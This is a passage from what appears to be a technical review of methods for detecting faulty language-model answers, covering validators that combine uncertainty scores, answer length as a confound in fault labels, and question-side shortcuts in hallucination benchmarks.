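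Blocking an output is safe only if the surrounding system can do something else, such as slow a vehicle or call an operator. A monitor that blocks too often makes the system unusable, so its false alarms matter as much as the errors it catches. The same group later benchmarked such monitors in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026).

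### First combinations for language models

Bouchard and Chauhan combined scores for language models with a weighted average, searching for the weights that gave the best result on labelled answers. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. They tested the method on six sets of 1,000 questions, covering arithmetic, multiple choice and open factual questions.

Their main argument for combining scores is that the best single score varies by task. On answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, the probability of the least likely token was among the best scores for real search questions but one of the worst for school mathematics. On a set of simple word problems, the entropy of the sampled meanings had an AUROC of 0.88, while the model's judgement of its own answers had 0.51, almost the same as guessing.

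The combination did less well against the best single score on each set. It ranked first or second by AUROC on four of the six sets. Its F1, calculated here with correct answers as the positive class, beat the best single score on one set (0.62 against 0.58 on school mathematics), tied on two and was lower on three, by at most 0.04. Bouchard and Chauhan conclude that the combination typically outperforms its components, which is fair for the typical component but not for the best one.

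They also tried logistic regression and found that most of the single scores beat it. They gave no reason, and they found the opposite in later work.

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) provides independent support for combining metrics. According to Chauhan and colleagues, linear combinations in that study beat the best single method with as few as 100 labelled examples. A single decision tree was generally not competitive.

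### A comparison across 32 settings

Chauhan and colleagues ran a much broader test, with four base models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and nine datasets. Five datasets had 1,000 short-answer questions each: two on mathematics (BigMath and OpenR1-Math), two on facts (HotpotQA and SimpleQA) and one on reading comprehension (DROP). Two more had 442 and 610 programming problems. Of the last two, one asked for a paragraph about each of 500 rivers and the other for a paragraph about each of 84 edible mushrooms. The researchers pooled the two programming datasets for the main comparison, which left 32 settings (eight datasets with four models each).

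The scores came from several families:

- **Token probabilities from a single answer:** for example their geometric mean, minimum, margin and entropy.
- **Agreement among ten extra samples:** for programs, a language model judged whether two versions would give the same results on every valid input.
- **Mixtures of the two:** for example the average probability of all the sampled answers.
- **Self-ratings:** a stated confidence and P(True).
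- **Support for single claims:** used only for the paragraphs, which contained about 32 claims each.

The last family of scores comes from a program that links each claim to the sampled paragraphs that support it. A claim that most of the samples support is more likely to be true than one that appears only once. The simplest score is the average probability, across the ten samples, that a sample implies the claim. The validator judged each claim separately, so one paragraph could contain both flagged and unflagged claims.

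Test cases provided the fault labels for programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled short answers by comparing them with reference answers, and claims by comparing them with Wikipedia articles. Two people checked 400 of the short-answer labels. One agreed with 98.8% of them and the other with 96.2%, and the two agreed with each other on 97.5%, so Gemini's errors probably had little effect on the short-answer results.

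The researchers trained four kinds of validator: logistic regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and the earlier weighted average. They repeated the experiment on 25 random splits, each using 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing.

#### How the winners were chosen

The best validator had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of the 32 settings. Its AUROC was lower for Gemini 2.5 Flash on BigMath (0.85 against 0.86) and equal for GPT-4o-mini on SimpleQA.

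Chauhan and colleagues chose the best single score by its result on the test data. They point out that this favours the single score, since a developer could not do the same in practice. But their figures for the best validator also match the highest of the four validators' test results, and they describe no separate data for choosing among the four. For short answers, the comparison is therefore between the best of 4 validators and the best of 19 single scores, both chosen by their test results.

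Fixing the type of validator in advance removes that advantage. In the published AUROCs, which are rounded to two decimals, logistic regression alone beat the best single score in 25 settings, tied in 5 and lost in 2. A random forest alone won in 24, tied in 5 and lost in 3. The single score kept its own advantage in these counts, so the overall result holds up well.

#### How large the gains were

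On the short-answer datasets, the best validator's AUROC was on average 0.03 higher than that of the best single score. This means the validator would correctly order about three more of every 100 pairs of one faulty and one sound answer. The largest gain was for Gemini 2.5 Pro on OpenR1-Math, from 0.832 to 0.898.

Some of the smaller leads are uncertain because faults were rare. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 94% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, which leaves about 60 faults in the dataset and 18 in each test set. All 25 splits reuse those 60 faults, so the confidence intervals show how results vary between splits of the same questions and may understate how much results would change with new ones. The comparison also has no baseline that uses answer length alone, so we can't tell how much of either side's success comes from length.

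Training a validator on labels can detect faults better than combining metrics with a fixed formula. CoCoA, an existing method that needs no training, multiplies an answer's average token probability by its similarity to the sampled answers. It was the best single score for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BigMath, with an AUROC of 0.82, but the best trained validator reached 0.88.

The gain in calibration looks larger. The best validator had a lower expected calibration error than any single score in 29 of the 32 settings, and its error never exceeded 0.06. On SimpleQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, average token entropy had an error of 0.64, compared with 0.05 for a random forest. The gain depends on the type of validator, since the weighted average had an error of 0.42 on the same data. Its weights maximise AUROC, which depends only on how the answers are ranked, so training does not fit its output to the true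 fault rate.

However, Chauhan and colleagues used the single scores without recalibrating them. Anyone with enough labels to train a validator could also use those labels to recalibrate a single score, as Mbacke and colleagues did with temperature scaling. A fair comparison would use a recalibrated single score, and the validator's advantage would probably be much smaller.

#### How many labels the validators needed

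The simpler validators needed few labels. The weighted average stopped improving after 100 to 200 labelled answers. Logistic regression often levelled off at a similar point, though it needed 200 to 300 in most short-answer settings and up to 500 on some datasets. Random forests and gradient boosting generally needed 300 to 500. Gradient boosting sometimes got worse with more data. On GPT-4o-mini's claims about rivers, for example, its AUROC fell from 0.674 to 0.663.

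A validator needs examples of both faulty and sound answers, so the total number of labels can be misleading. A hundred HotpotQA answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro would include about 6 faulty ones, while a hundred SimpleQA answers from GPT-4o-mini, which got 8% right, would include about 8 correct ones. A developer should count the rarer kind when planning how much to label.

#### Which metrics were worth combining

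Many developers cannot obtain token probabilities, so Chauhan and colleagues also trained validators on restricted sets of metrics for the short-answer tasks. The validator trained only on black-box metrics beat the best black-box score in 19 of 20 settings. The validator trained only on metrics from a single answer's token probabilities beat the best score of that kind in 11 of 20.

A simple model explains why some combinations help more than others. Take two metrics that separate faulty from sound outputs equally well. Each has a standard deviation of 1 within both groups, and its average is higher by d among the faulty outputs. Within each group, the two metrics have a correlation of ρ. The average of their sum is higher by 2d among the faulty outputs, and the sum has a standard deviation of √(2 + 2ρ). In units of its own standard deviation, the sum therefore separates the groups by

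d · √(2 / (1 + ρ)).

If a metric is normally distributed within the faulty and correct groups, its AUROC is Φ(separation / √2), where separation is the distance between the group means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two metrics each have an AUROC of 0.74 and are uncorrelated within each group, their sum has an AUROC of 0.82. With a correlation of 0.9, the sum reaches only 0.745, because the second metric mostly repeats the first.

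The single-answer white-box metrics probably overlap in this way, since all six come from the same token probabilities. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on BigMath, each of the six had an AUROC of 0.74, and so did the best validator trained on them. The black-box metrics compare answers in more varied ways, by exact wording, contradiction, similarity and grouping by meaning.

The count of 19 wins in 20 makes the black-box validators look stronger than they are, because each one had to beat only black-box scores. Averaging the published AUROCs over the five short-answer datasets gives a different picture:

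| Base model | Best single score of any kind | Validator, single-answer white-box metrics | Validator, black-box metrics | Validator, all metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.810 | 0.709 | 0.798 | 0.829 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.799 | 0.662 | 0.798 | 0.845 |
| GPT-4o | 0.788 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.755 | 0.756 | 0.755 | 0.785 |

A validator limited to black-box metrics did about as well as the best single score of any kind, beating it in 10 of the 20 settings, tying in 1 and losing in 9. Black-box validators trailed full ones by about 0.03 on average, which is as large as the whole gain from combining metrics, though Chauhan and colleagues describe them as nearly as effective. They are still a good choice for a developer without access to token probabilities, who can't use most of the stronger single scores either.

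The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA need caution. The best black-box score has an AUROC of 0.828, but the best score of any kind has 0.818. These figures cannot both be right for the same data, because the full set includes the black-box scores. This is also the only entry where the black-box validator beat the full one.

Neither restricted set included P(True), which needs token probabilities and an extra call to the model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, P(True) alone had an AUROC of 0.86 on both mathematics datasets. The best full validator reached 0.85 on one and 0.90 on the other, but needed ten extra answers per question as well as the self-ratings. Long answers require even more computation. With ten samples, scoring the claims in one paragraph takes 21 additional calls to a helper model, plus a check of every distinct claim against every sample. A developer with a limited budget should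 therefore test P(True) first, then see whether sampling improves detection enough to justify the extra calls.

#### Use on new data

To test transfer, Chauhan and colleagues trained each validator on one dataset and tested it on another of the same type. The pairs were two mathematics sets, two factual sets, rivers and mushrooms, and two kinds of programming problem. The transferred validator beat the best single score in 23 of 28 settings, tied it in 2 and did worse in 3. Its AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than that of a validator trained on the target dataset, and in 13 settings it was no lower.

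These results are encouraging but somewhat optimistic, because the researchers again reported the best type of validator for each case, which a developer without labels from the new dataset could not identify. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the validator's probabilities are still accurate on new data. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 6% of HotpotQA questions wrong but 46% of SimpleQA questions. A validator trained on HotpotQA could rank SimpleQA answers well and still greatly underestimate how many are faulty. A few dozen labels from the new data would be enough to reveal an error that large.

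The datasets in each pair were also closely related. For instance, the river and mushroom questions used the same wording with a different name filled in. Chauhan and colleagues did not test transfer between domains, such as from mathematics to factual questions, or between base models, such as from GPT-4o to Gemini. They warn that losses in those cases may be substantially larger.

Their figures suggest that a validator may perform worse when the base model changes. On SimpleQA, the probability of the least likely token had an AUROC of 0.80 for GPT-4o but 0.54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A validator that had learned to rely on that metric with GPT-4o would get little useful signal from it with Gemini. Until someone tests this kind of transfer, a developer who replaces the base model should collect new labels and refit the validator.

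## Whether answer length is a sign of faults or a shortcut

Answer length may explain part of what Chauhan and colleagues' validators and single scores detected. Measuring length takes almost no computation, and in some studies it predicts fault labels nearly as well as methods that need ten extra answers. Whether a developer should rely on length depends on why it predicts the labels. Longer answers may contain more false claims, a base model may produce longer answers when its uncertainty is high, or the labelling method may mark long answers as faulty even when they are right.

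### Why length can predict a fault label

Suppose each claim in an answer has the same chance e of being false, independently of the others. An answer with n claims then contains at least one false claim with probability

1 − (1 − e)^n.

If each claim independently has a probability e = 0.055 of being false, an answer with 10 claims has a 43% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with 50 has a 94% chance. If one false claim makes an answer faulty, length predicts the label even though claims in long answers are just as reliable as those in short ones.

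Claims in longer answers seem to be slightly less reliable. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that about 94.5% of the facts in 100-word biographies were correct, compared with 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at about 500. If errors are independent, raising the error rate per claim from 5.5% to 9.5% increases the chance of at least one error in 50 claims only from 94% to 99%. The number of claims therefore affects that chance much more than the drop in their accuracy does.

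Another possible explanation is that models ramble when they are unsure. People often do this, and *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) tests whether language models do too. The researchers split answers by length and compared the base model's uncertainty in each group. For open models they used perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so it is high when the model gave its own words low probability. They also built a system that puts each question to a weak model first and moves on to a stronger one if the answer is too wordy. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that faulty answers may also run long because, after an early mistake, a model adds more false statements to stay consistent with it.

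The labelling method can also create the link, as when ROUGE rejected the six-word answer about the capital of France. ROUGE-L, the version that many studies of hallucination use, counts the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Suppose a correct answer of n words contains all r words of the reference. Its precision is r/n and its recall is 1, so

F1 = 2r / (n + r).

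With the common cut-off of 0.3, the answer passes only if its length n is at most about 5.7 times the reference length r. When the reference is a single word, a correct answer longer than five words fails.

Such labels can make a useless metric look good. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are faulty, and half of the faulty answers and half of the sound ones are long. Length is then unrelated to faults, and its true AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the labelling method wrongly marks the 25 long sound answers as faulty. Then 75 answers are labelled faulty, 50 of them long, and 25 are labelled sound, all of them short. With ties counted as half, the measured AUROC of length is 0.83.

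Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Label errors unrelated to a metric only move its AUROC towards 0.5, but errors that depend on something the metric also depends on can raise or lower it. They tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of labelling, on four datasets and four base models. Answer length did about as well as the other methods when the labels came from word overlap or a similar comparison of texts, but ranked last when they came from a judge model. Four people also checked each of 450 answers, and the judge-based labels agreed best with their assessments.

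### The same detectors with two sets of labels

*The Illusion of Progress* measures the effect on standard hallucination detectors. The researchers had two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, answer 3,610 search queries from NQ-Open, 3,842 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 4,150 questions from SQuAD, without the passages that SQuAD normally supplies. The prompt asked for the shortest possible answer, and one version also included five examples of short answers.

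For each question, they generated one main answer and ten more varied samples. They labelled the main answer twice, once using ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Besides the published detectors, they tried three length scores: the length of the main answer, the mean length of the ten samples and the standard deviation of those ten lengths.

When Mistral answered NQ-Open questions with no examples in the prompt, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE labels but 0.584 with judge labels. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower figure, but measured from the starting figure, the drop is 31%. Perplexity's lead over guessing shrank by about three-quarters, which is more telling.

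Length's AUROC fell even further, from 0.934 with ROUGE labels to 0.634 with judge labels. Length had beaten semantic entropy, the measure of agreement in meaning that Farquhar and colleagues introduced, but with judge labels semantic entropy was clearly better, at 0.729. The AUROCs in the table are averages over the three datasets.

| Base model and prompt | Length, ROUGE labels | Length, judge labels | Best length score, judge labels | Semantic entropy, ROUGE labels | Semantic entropy, judge labels |
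|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no examples | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Llama, five examples | 0.692 | 0.671 | 0.751 | 0.742 | 0.773 |
| Mistral, no examples | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Mistral, five examples | 0.865 | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.750 | 0.732 |

The paper's claim that simple length scores rival semantic entropy holds mainly for the prompt with examples, where the best length score comes within about 0.02. Without examples, the gap is 0.07 to 0.08. The closest scores, the mean and standard deviation of length, still take a fair amount of computation because they need the same ten samples as semantic entropy. The standard deviation also partly measures agreement, because answers of very different lengths are unlikely to be the same answer.

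Mistral's results changed so much because it often gave long answers despite being asked to be brief. Without examples, ROUGE marked 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers as correct and the judge marked 39.0%, so ROUGE rejected at least four-fifths of the answers that the judge accepted. Five examples of short answers raised ROUGE's figure to 20.9%, while the judge's fell slightly to 35.8%, so most of the apparent improvement under ROUGE came from a change of style.

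ROUGE labels do not inflate every detector's score. For Llama on TriviaQA without examples, the perplexity detector scored higher with judge labels (0.789) than with ROUGE labels (0.733).

Three people checked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers to find out which labels were closer to the truth. The researchers deliberately included cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, rather than taking an ordinary random sample. An appendix describes the whole set as such conflicts, but that cannot be quite right, because ROUGE and the judge each caught 95.7% of the faults that people found. If the two methods had disagreed on every answer, exactly one of them would have caught each fault, and the two percentages would add up to 100. The set must contain many answers that both labelled faulty.

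People agreed with 40% of ROUGE's fault labels and 74% of the judge's. Both methods probably do better on ordinary answers than on these, where they disagree and at least one must be wrong. The check still favours the judge by a wide margin, but it covered only one base model and one dataset.

Even with judge labels, some of length's remaining success may come from refusals. The judge labels refusals as faults, and Llama refused 692 of the NQ-Open questions when it had examples. These refusals make up about a quarter of its faulty answers. A sentence explaining that the model lacks the information is much longer than a name or a date, so a length score would catch these refusals. A search for a few stock phrases would catch them too, so detecting them doesn't require a validator.

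### Length in mathematics, where the grader ignores it

Judge models could favour answers of a certain length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoided this problem by using questions with a number or an option letter as the answer and grading by exact match. This method compares only the final answer, so it does not penalise a solution for being long. Eight open models answered 1,171 problems eight times each.

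Length still predicted errors well on open-ended mathematics, with AUROCs from 0.757 to 0.965. On multiple-choice questions the AUROCs ranged from 0.521 to 0.798. These may be slightly too high, because the grader marked responses wrong when it could not match them to one of the options, and such responses tended to be long.

Althoubi argues that length predicts errors in mathematics because solutions vary widely in length and harder problems have longer ones. Devic and colleagues, whose work Althoubi discusses, had instead credited the training that teaches models to reason at length. They found AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models. But on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Althoubi found almost the same average AUROC for reasoning models (0.872) and others (0.878). Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training, scored highest. Devic and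 colleagues had used knowledge and multiple-choice questions, where answer lengths vary little, so the format of the answers can explain the difference.

A validator can pick up length from metrics that seem to measure something else. A count of words that suggest doubt, for example, tends to rise with length because long solutions contain more of every kind of word. Althoubi counted words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 solutions, and the count had an AUROC of 0.807. Althoubi then fitted a line that predicted the count from solution length and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted counts, which lowered the AUROC to 0.474.

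Length also transferred badly. When Althoubi switched from MATH-500 to four other benchmarks, length's AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220, depending on the model. Length lost more than any other signal in six of the eight models. Part of the loss comes from the change of format, since two of the four benchmarks were multiple choice, but a deployed validator may well face such changes.

### Chest X-ray reports and mixed base models

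In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) found a strong link between answer length and faults in medical image reading. They gave 856 chest X-rays to six vision-language models, which take an image and a question and return text. Each model described each X-ray, answered a yes-or-no question about one finding and proposed possible diagnoses, producing 15,408 outputs in total. A program searched each output for 12 kinds of abnormality, allowing for phrases such as "no evidence of", and labelled the output faulty if it invented or missed an abnormality. On 250 outputs that people also checked, these labels had a precision of 0.976 and a recall of 0.943.

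Faulty outputs averaged 1,297 characters and sound ones averaged 402. A logistic regression that used only length had an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's stated confidence, the type of question and the number of abnormalities in the image raised the AUROC to 0.858. Wang and Li conclude that length captures most of the predictable risk.

They also report an AUROC of 0.782 for raw length across all outputs, but do not explain why this differs from 0.843. A logistic regression on one metric either keeps the order of the outputs or reverses it, so it cannot improve on the ranking that length already gives. The two figures probably describe different sets of outputs. The regressions may have left out outputs with no readable confidence rating, which were common for one of the models.

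The type of question explains much of the result. Answers to the yes-or-no questions averaged 299 characters, while the lists of possible diagnoses averaged 1,876. Every model that writes free text had a fault rate of at least 96% on the diagnosis task. A list of conditions that might be present tends to include some that are not, so the task itself may account for part of that rate. Within each question type, length had an AUROC of 0.789 for diagnoses, 0.645 for descriptions and 0.449 for yes-or-no questions. A developer who knows the question type already has much of the information that length provides in the pooled data.

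Pooling different base models further distorts the relationship between length and faults. One of the six, BiomedCLIP, compares the image with a fixed list of findings and returns only those that match. Its outputs are therefore very short, yet 62% of them were faulty. Its 2,568 outputs could make up to five-sixths of the shortest fifth of the data. The pooled fault rate starts at 59% in that fifth, drops to 35% in the next and then climbs to 97% in the longest. The high rate in the shortest fifth is mostly due to this one unusual model, so it is not evidence that very short answers are risky in general.

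Pooling lowers the AUROC for the same reason. AUROC compares every faulty output with every sound one, including short faulty lists from BiomedCLIP with long sound reports from other models, and length ranks those pairs in the wrong order. For three of the models taken separately, the AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. The best pooled cut-off, 745 characters, would miss nearly all of BiomedCLIP's faults, because that model's outputs average no more than 128 characters. Pooling can also exaggerate the value of length. If one model is both wordier and less accurate than another, length will correlate with faults in the pooled data even if it doesn't within either model.

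### What remains after controlling for length

Leaving length out of a validator does not remove its influence, because other metrics depend on it. For instance, the probability of the least likely token tends to fall as answers get longer. If 1% of the tokens in sound answers have a probability below 0.1, a 20-token answer has an 18% chance of containing one, and a 200-token answer has an 87% chance. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) proposes a score that depends less on length than the confidence of the least likely word does, but it still raises more false alarms on the longest answers. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the detector EigenScore, which measures how much the model's internal states vary across repeated answers, correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

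Three studies from 2026 tested whether output metrics measure anything besides length. In one, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) sorted answers into length bands and compared faulty and sound answers only within a band. The answers came from RAGTruth, a collection of texts that models wrote from supplied documents. People had marked every passage that the documents did not support, and an answer counted as faulty if it contained at least one such passage.

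For Llama-2-13B, the fault rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest. Length had an AUROC of 0.75 overall, higher than any of the 46 uncertainty scores in the study. Within length bands, its average AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.57, as expected when comparing answers of similar length.

The results for other metrics depended on the base model. For Mistral, two scores based on token probabilities kept AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75 in all five length bands, so they measured something besides length. For both Llama models, the same scores performed close to or worse than guessing within the bands.

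Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, report a much stronger signal from perplexity. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system finds relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. They matched faulty and sound answers by word count for four base models on two datasets. On the matched answers, a classifier that used only length had an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.530, while perplexity had 0.81 to 0.91.

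But they had made the faulty answers themselves, by telling the model to introduce one unsupported detail, such as a different name, date or number. A model tends to give a low probability to a date that contradicts the passage, so the test suits perplexity. On 875 answers from RAGTruth with natural faults, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.584, and a logistic regression on perplexity and three other metrics reached 0.643. Other models had written the RAGTruth answers, which may also have weakened the signal. The matched test shows that perplexity can detect a fault without help from length, but it gives little evidence of how often perplexity will do so in use.

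*The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) used partial correlation, which measures how two quantities vary together after removing the variation a third explains. Its metric is the model's confidence in the first meaningful token of its answer, based on the entropy of the 100 most likely options. Across three base models and two sets of factual questions, this confidence score had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among ten samples.

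This confidence correlated with answer length at between −0.11 and −0.25. When Gabriel and Wang removed the effect of correctness, the correlation fell to between −0.02 and −0.04 on the PopQA dataset. On TriviaQA, it remained at about −0.18 for two of the three models, so among answers that were equally right or wrong, their longer ones still tended to begin with slightly less confidence.

That calculation does not directly answer the question a developer would ask, which is whether confidence still predicts correctness after removing the effect of length. The formula for this is

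r(c, h | l) = [r(c, h) − r(c, l) · r(h, l)] / √[(1 − r(c, l)²)(1 − r(h, l)²)],

where c is confidence, h is correctness and l is length. Suppose confidence and correctness have a correlation of 0.45, and correctness and length have one of −0.30. Even with the strongest link that Gabriel and Wang found between confidence and length, −0.25, the partial correlation is 0.41. Length could therefore explain only a small part of this metric's success. That makes sense, because the model computes the probabilities for the first token before it has written the rest of the answer.

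### What a new prompt can do

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are faulty, and 80% of the faulty answers and 20% of the sound ones are long. Flagging every long answer catches 160 faulty answers and raises 160 false alarms, so its precision is 50%.

The developer then adds a line to the prompt asking the base model to explain its answers politely and in full. The same 200 outputs are faulty, but now 70% of the sound answers are long.

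| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Long faulty answers | 160 | 160 |
| Long sound answers | 160 | 560 |
| Precision | 50% | 22% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| AUROC of long versus short | 0.80 | 0.55 |

A precision of 22% is hardly better than the 20% that picking outputs at random would give. Recall has not changed, so a team that only counts how many known faults the validator catches would not notice the problem.

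Estimates for a whole batch are also wrong. Under the old prompt, 50% of long answers and 6% of short ones were faulty, and a well-calibrated validator would have learned those probabilities. They give an expected fault rate of 38% for the new outputs. The true rate is still 20%, but the operations team would see the estimated rate nearly double on the day of the change.

How badly the rule fails depends on what the extra words contain. In the example they are padding. If the new prompt made the base model state more facts, some of the 400 newly long answers would contain new errors. If 160 of them did, 320 of the 720 long answers would be faulty, and precision would be 44%. A rule based on length works better after a change of prompt when length reflects the number of claims than when it reflects only style.

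### When length is legitimate evidence

Length is fair evidence when it predicts faults that people or a length-blind test would recognise, and when the cause of that link will still be present in use. The developer should check the labels first and, if they come from word overlap, have people relabel a sample of long answers. A drop in score as large as the one from 0.934 to 0.634 means that the validator has mostly learned the biases of the labelling method. The developer should then test the link between length and faults separately for each base model and type of question, because pooled data can hide a real link or create a false one.

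If one false claim makes an answer faulty, length is a legitimate but crude sign of risk. A reviewer cannot use it to identify which claim to check, and if nearly every long answer contains an error, flagging them all saves no work. Counting the claims is more direct, and judging each claim separately is better still.

Using length can also be justified for rambling and for long mathematical solutions, as long as the base model, the prompt and the kind of question stay the same. If any of these changes, the developer needs new labels. The developer can detect some changes without labels by tracking answer length. In the example above, a simple count would show the share of long answers rising from 32% to 72%.

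Althoubi recommends reporting a length-only baseline beside every new signal, or removing the effect of length first. If a validator relies mainly on length, the developer could replace it with a word count and avoid generating the ten extra samples.

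## Whether clues in the question are fair evidence

Besides length, a validator can use the question itself as a shortcut, as Seo and colleagues warn. A validator that relies only on the question assigns the same fault probability to right and wrong answers to it, yet can still do well on a standard test.

### A validator that receives only the subject

Suppose a base model answers 500 history questions and 500 science questions, and 60% of the history answers and 10% of the science answers are faulty. The validator's only input is the subject. In training, it learns these two rates, so it gives every history answer a fault probability of 0.6 and every science answer 0.1.

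| Subject | Faulty answers | Sound answers | Fault probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 300 | 200 | 0.6 |
| Science | 50 | 450 | 0.1 |

There are 350 × 650 = 227,500 pairs of one faulty and one sound answer. In 300 × 450 = 135,000 of them, the faulty answer is about history and the sound one about science, so the validator ranks them correctly. In 50 × 200 = 10,000 pairs the subjects are reversed, so it ranks them wrongly. In the other 82,500 pairs, both answers have the same subject, so they tie, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is (135,000 + 41,250) / 227,500, or 0.77. Within either subject alone, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

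An AUROC of 0.77 is respectable, since the best single scores in Chauhan and colleagues' comparison averaged 0.755 to 0.810 on short answers, depending on the base model. This validator is also perfectly calibrated.

The validator would even be useful, because a team with time to review 500 answers would find 300 of the 350 faults by checking all the history answers, compared with about 175 in a random sample. But its scores wouldn't help the team decide which history answers to check first. And if a new version of the base model reduced the fault rate in history to 10%, the validator would still predict 60% for those answers. Its AUROC would drop to 0.5, and it would estimate that 35% of a batch was faulty when the true rate was 10%.

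### How questions give away the fault labels

Seo and colleagues looked for such clues in question sets used to test hallucination detectors. Some clues come from incomplete answer keys. One question in ParaRel, a set of simple factual prompts, asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, and the key accepts only "physics". Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that answers "mathematics" is right but its answer is labeled faulty. A validator trained on these labels can learn to predict a fault whenever a question asks about someone's field of work. Questions in another set, Mintaka, avoid this problem by including enough conditions that only one answer fits.

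Other clues predict real faults. Llama-3-8B answered nearly all the questions in some ParaRel domains correctly and hardly any in others. The question's format is also a useful clue, since guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. On Mintaka, the same model answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly but only 40% of numerical ones. Questions such as "How old is Barack Obama?" are hard for any model that doesn't know today's date.

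Seo and colleagues accept that a question's subject gives a rough estimate of risk, but object that the estimate is too coarse. A model that is weak in history may still know a lot about Abraham Lincoln, and a validator that relies on the subject would flag its correct answers about him.

### Measuring how much the question gives away

Their own experiments predict errors before the base model has written its answer. A small neural network, called a probe, takes as input the model's hidden states, the numbers its layers compute while processing text, at the point where the answer will begin. From these it learns to predict whether the answer will be right. For Llama-3-8B, each layer supplies 4,096 of these numbers.

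Hidden states contain question-side information, such as the subject, mixed with model-side information, such as whether the model has learned the fact in question. Seo and colleagues separate the two by subtraction:

A(model side) ≈ A(both) − A(question side),

where A is an evaluation measure such as AUROC. They call the last term the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE.

To estimate how well the question alone predicts the base model's errors, they pass the same questions to sBERT, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers describing its content. A second classifier learns to predict the errors from those numbers. sBERT has 22.7 million parameters, too few to store many facts, and no access to the base model, so they assume that any success the classifier has must come from the question.

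The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3-8B, and the gaps were calculated before rounding. The Explain set contains requests to explain a named person, place or work. "One-word confidence" is a score based on the probabilities of the most likely first tokens when the model is told to answer in one word.

| Questions | Question only (AQE) | Hidden states | Gap | One-word confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
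| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 | 0.692 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 | 0.731 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 | 0.721 |
| Mintaka, fewer formats, new domains | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 | 0.755 |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 | 0.777 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 | 0.738 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 | 0.629 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 | 0.623 |

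Two of these gaps differ from the published ones. For the original Mintaka questions, the published gap of 0.085 does not equal the difference between the two AUROCs. For the original HotpotQA questions, the published gap of 0.122 uses a question-only figure that the paper elsewhere reports for another dataset, HaluEval.

On the original questions, sBERT scored at least 0.667 without any information about the base model. To reduce the clues, Seo and colleagues removed some question formats and tested the probes on subjects absent from training. On Mintaka, for example, they removed yes-or-no and number questions, trained on books, films, music and sports, and tested on the other subjects, such as history and politics. On ParaRel, they trained on 15 domains and tested on 16 others.

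The ParaRel probe's AUROC fell from 0.888 to 0.703, so a large part of its success depended on seeing familiar domains. One-word confidence, a single score, held up better. It beat the probe on the refined versions of ParaRel, Mintaka and HotpotQA, though only by 0.006 on HotpotQA. It did poorly on Explain, which asks for long answers.

Some question-side effect remained after these changes, and sBERT may miss clues that the base model's richer hidden states contain. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) warns that when a model fails with part of the input, the data may still contain shortcuts that are visible only in the full input. In its example, a model judges whether a second sentence follows from a first. Adding a single word from the first sentence was enough to solve 15% of the examples that a model could not solve from the second sentence alone.

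### Whether the two effects add

The subtraction assumes that question-side and model-side effects add up, but in general they can't, because AUROC cannot exceed 1. A perfect detector for the history and science answers, which checks each answer against the facts and ignores the subject, has an AUROC of 1. Subtracting the subject's 0.77 leaves only 0.23. If the two subjects had equal fault rates, the subtraction would leave 0.5 for the same detector.

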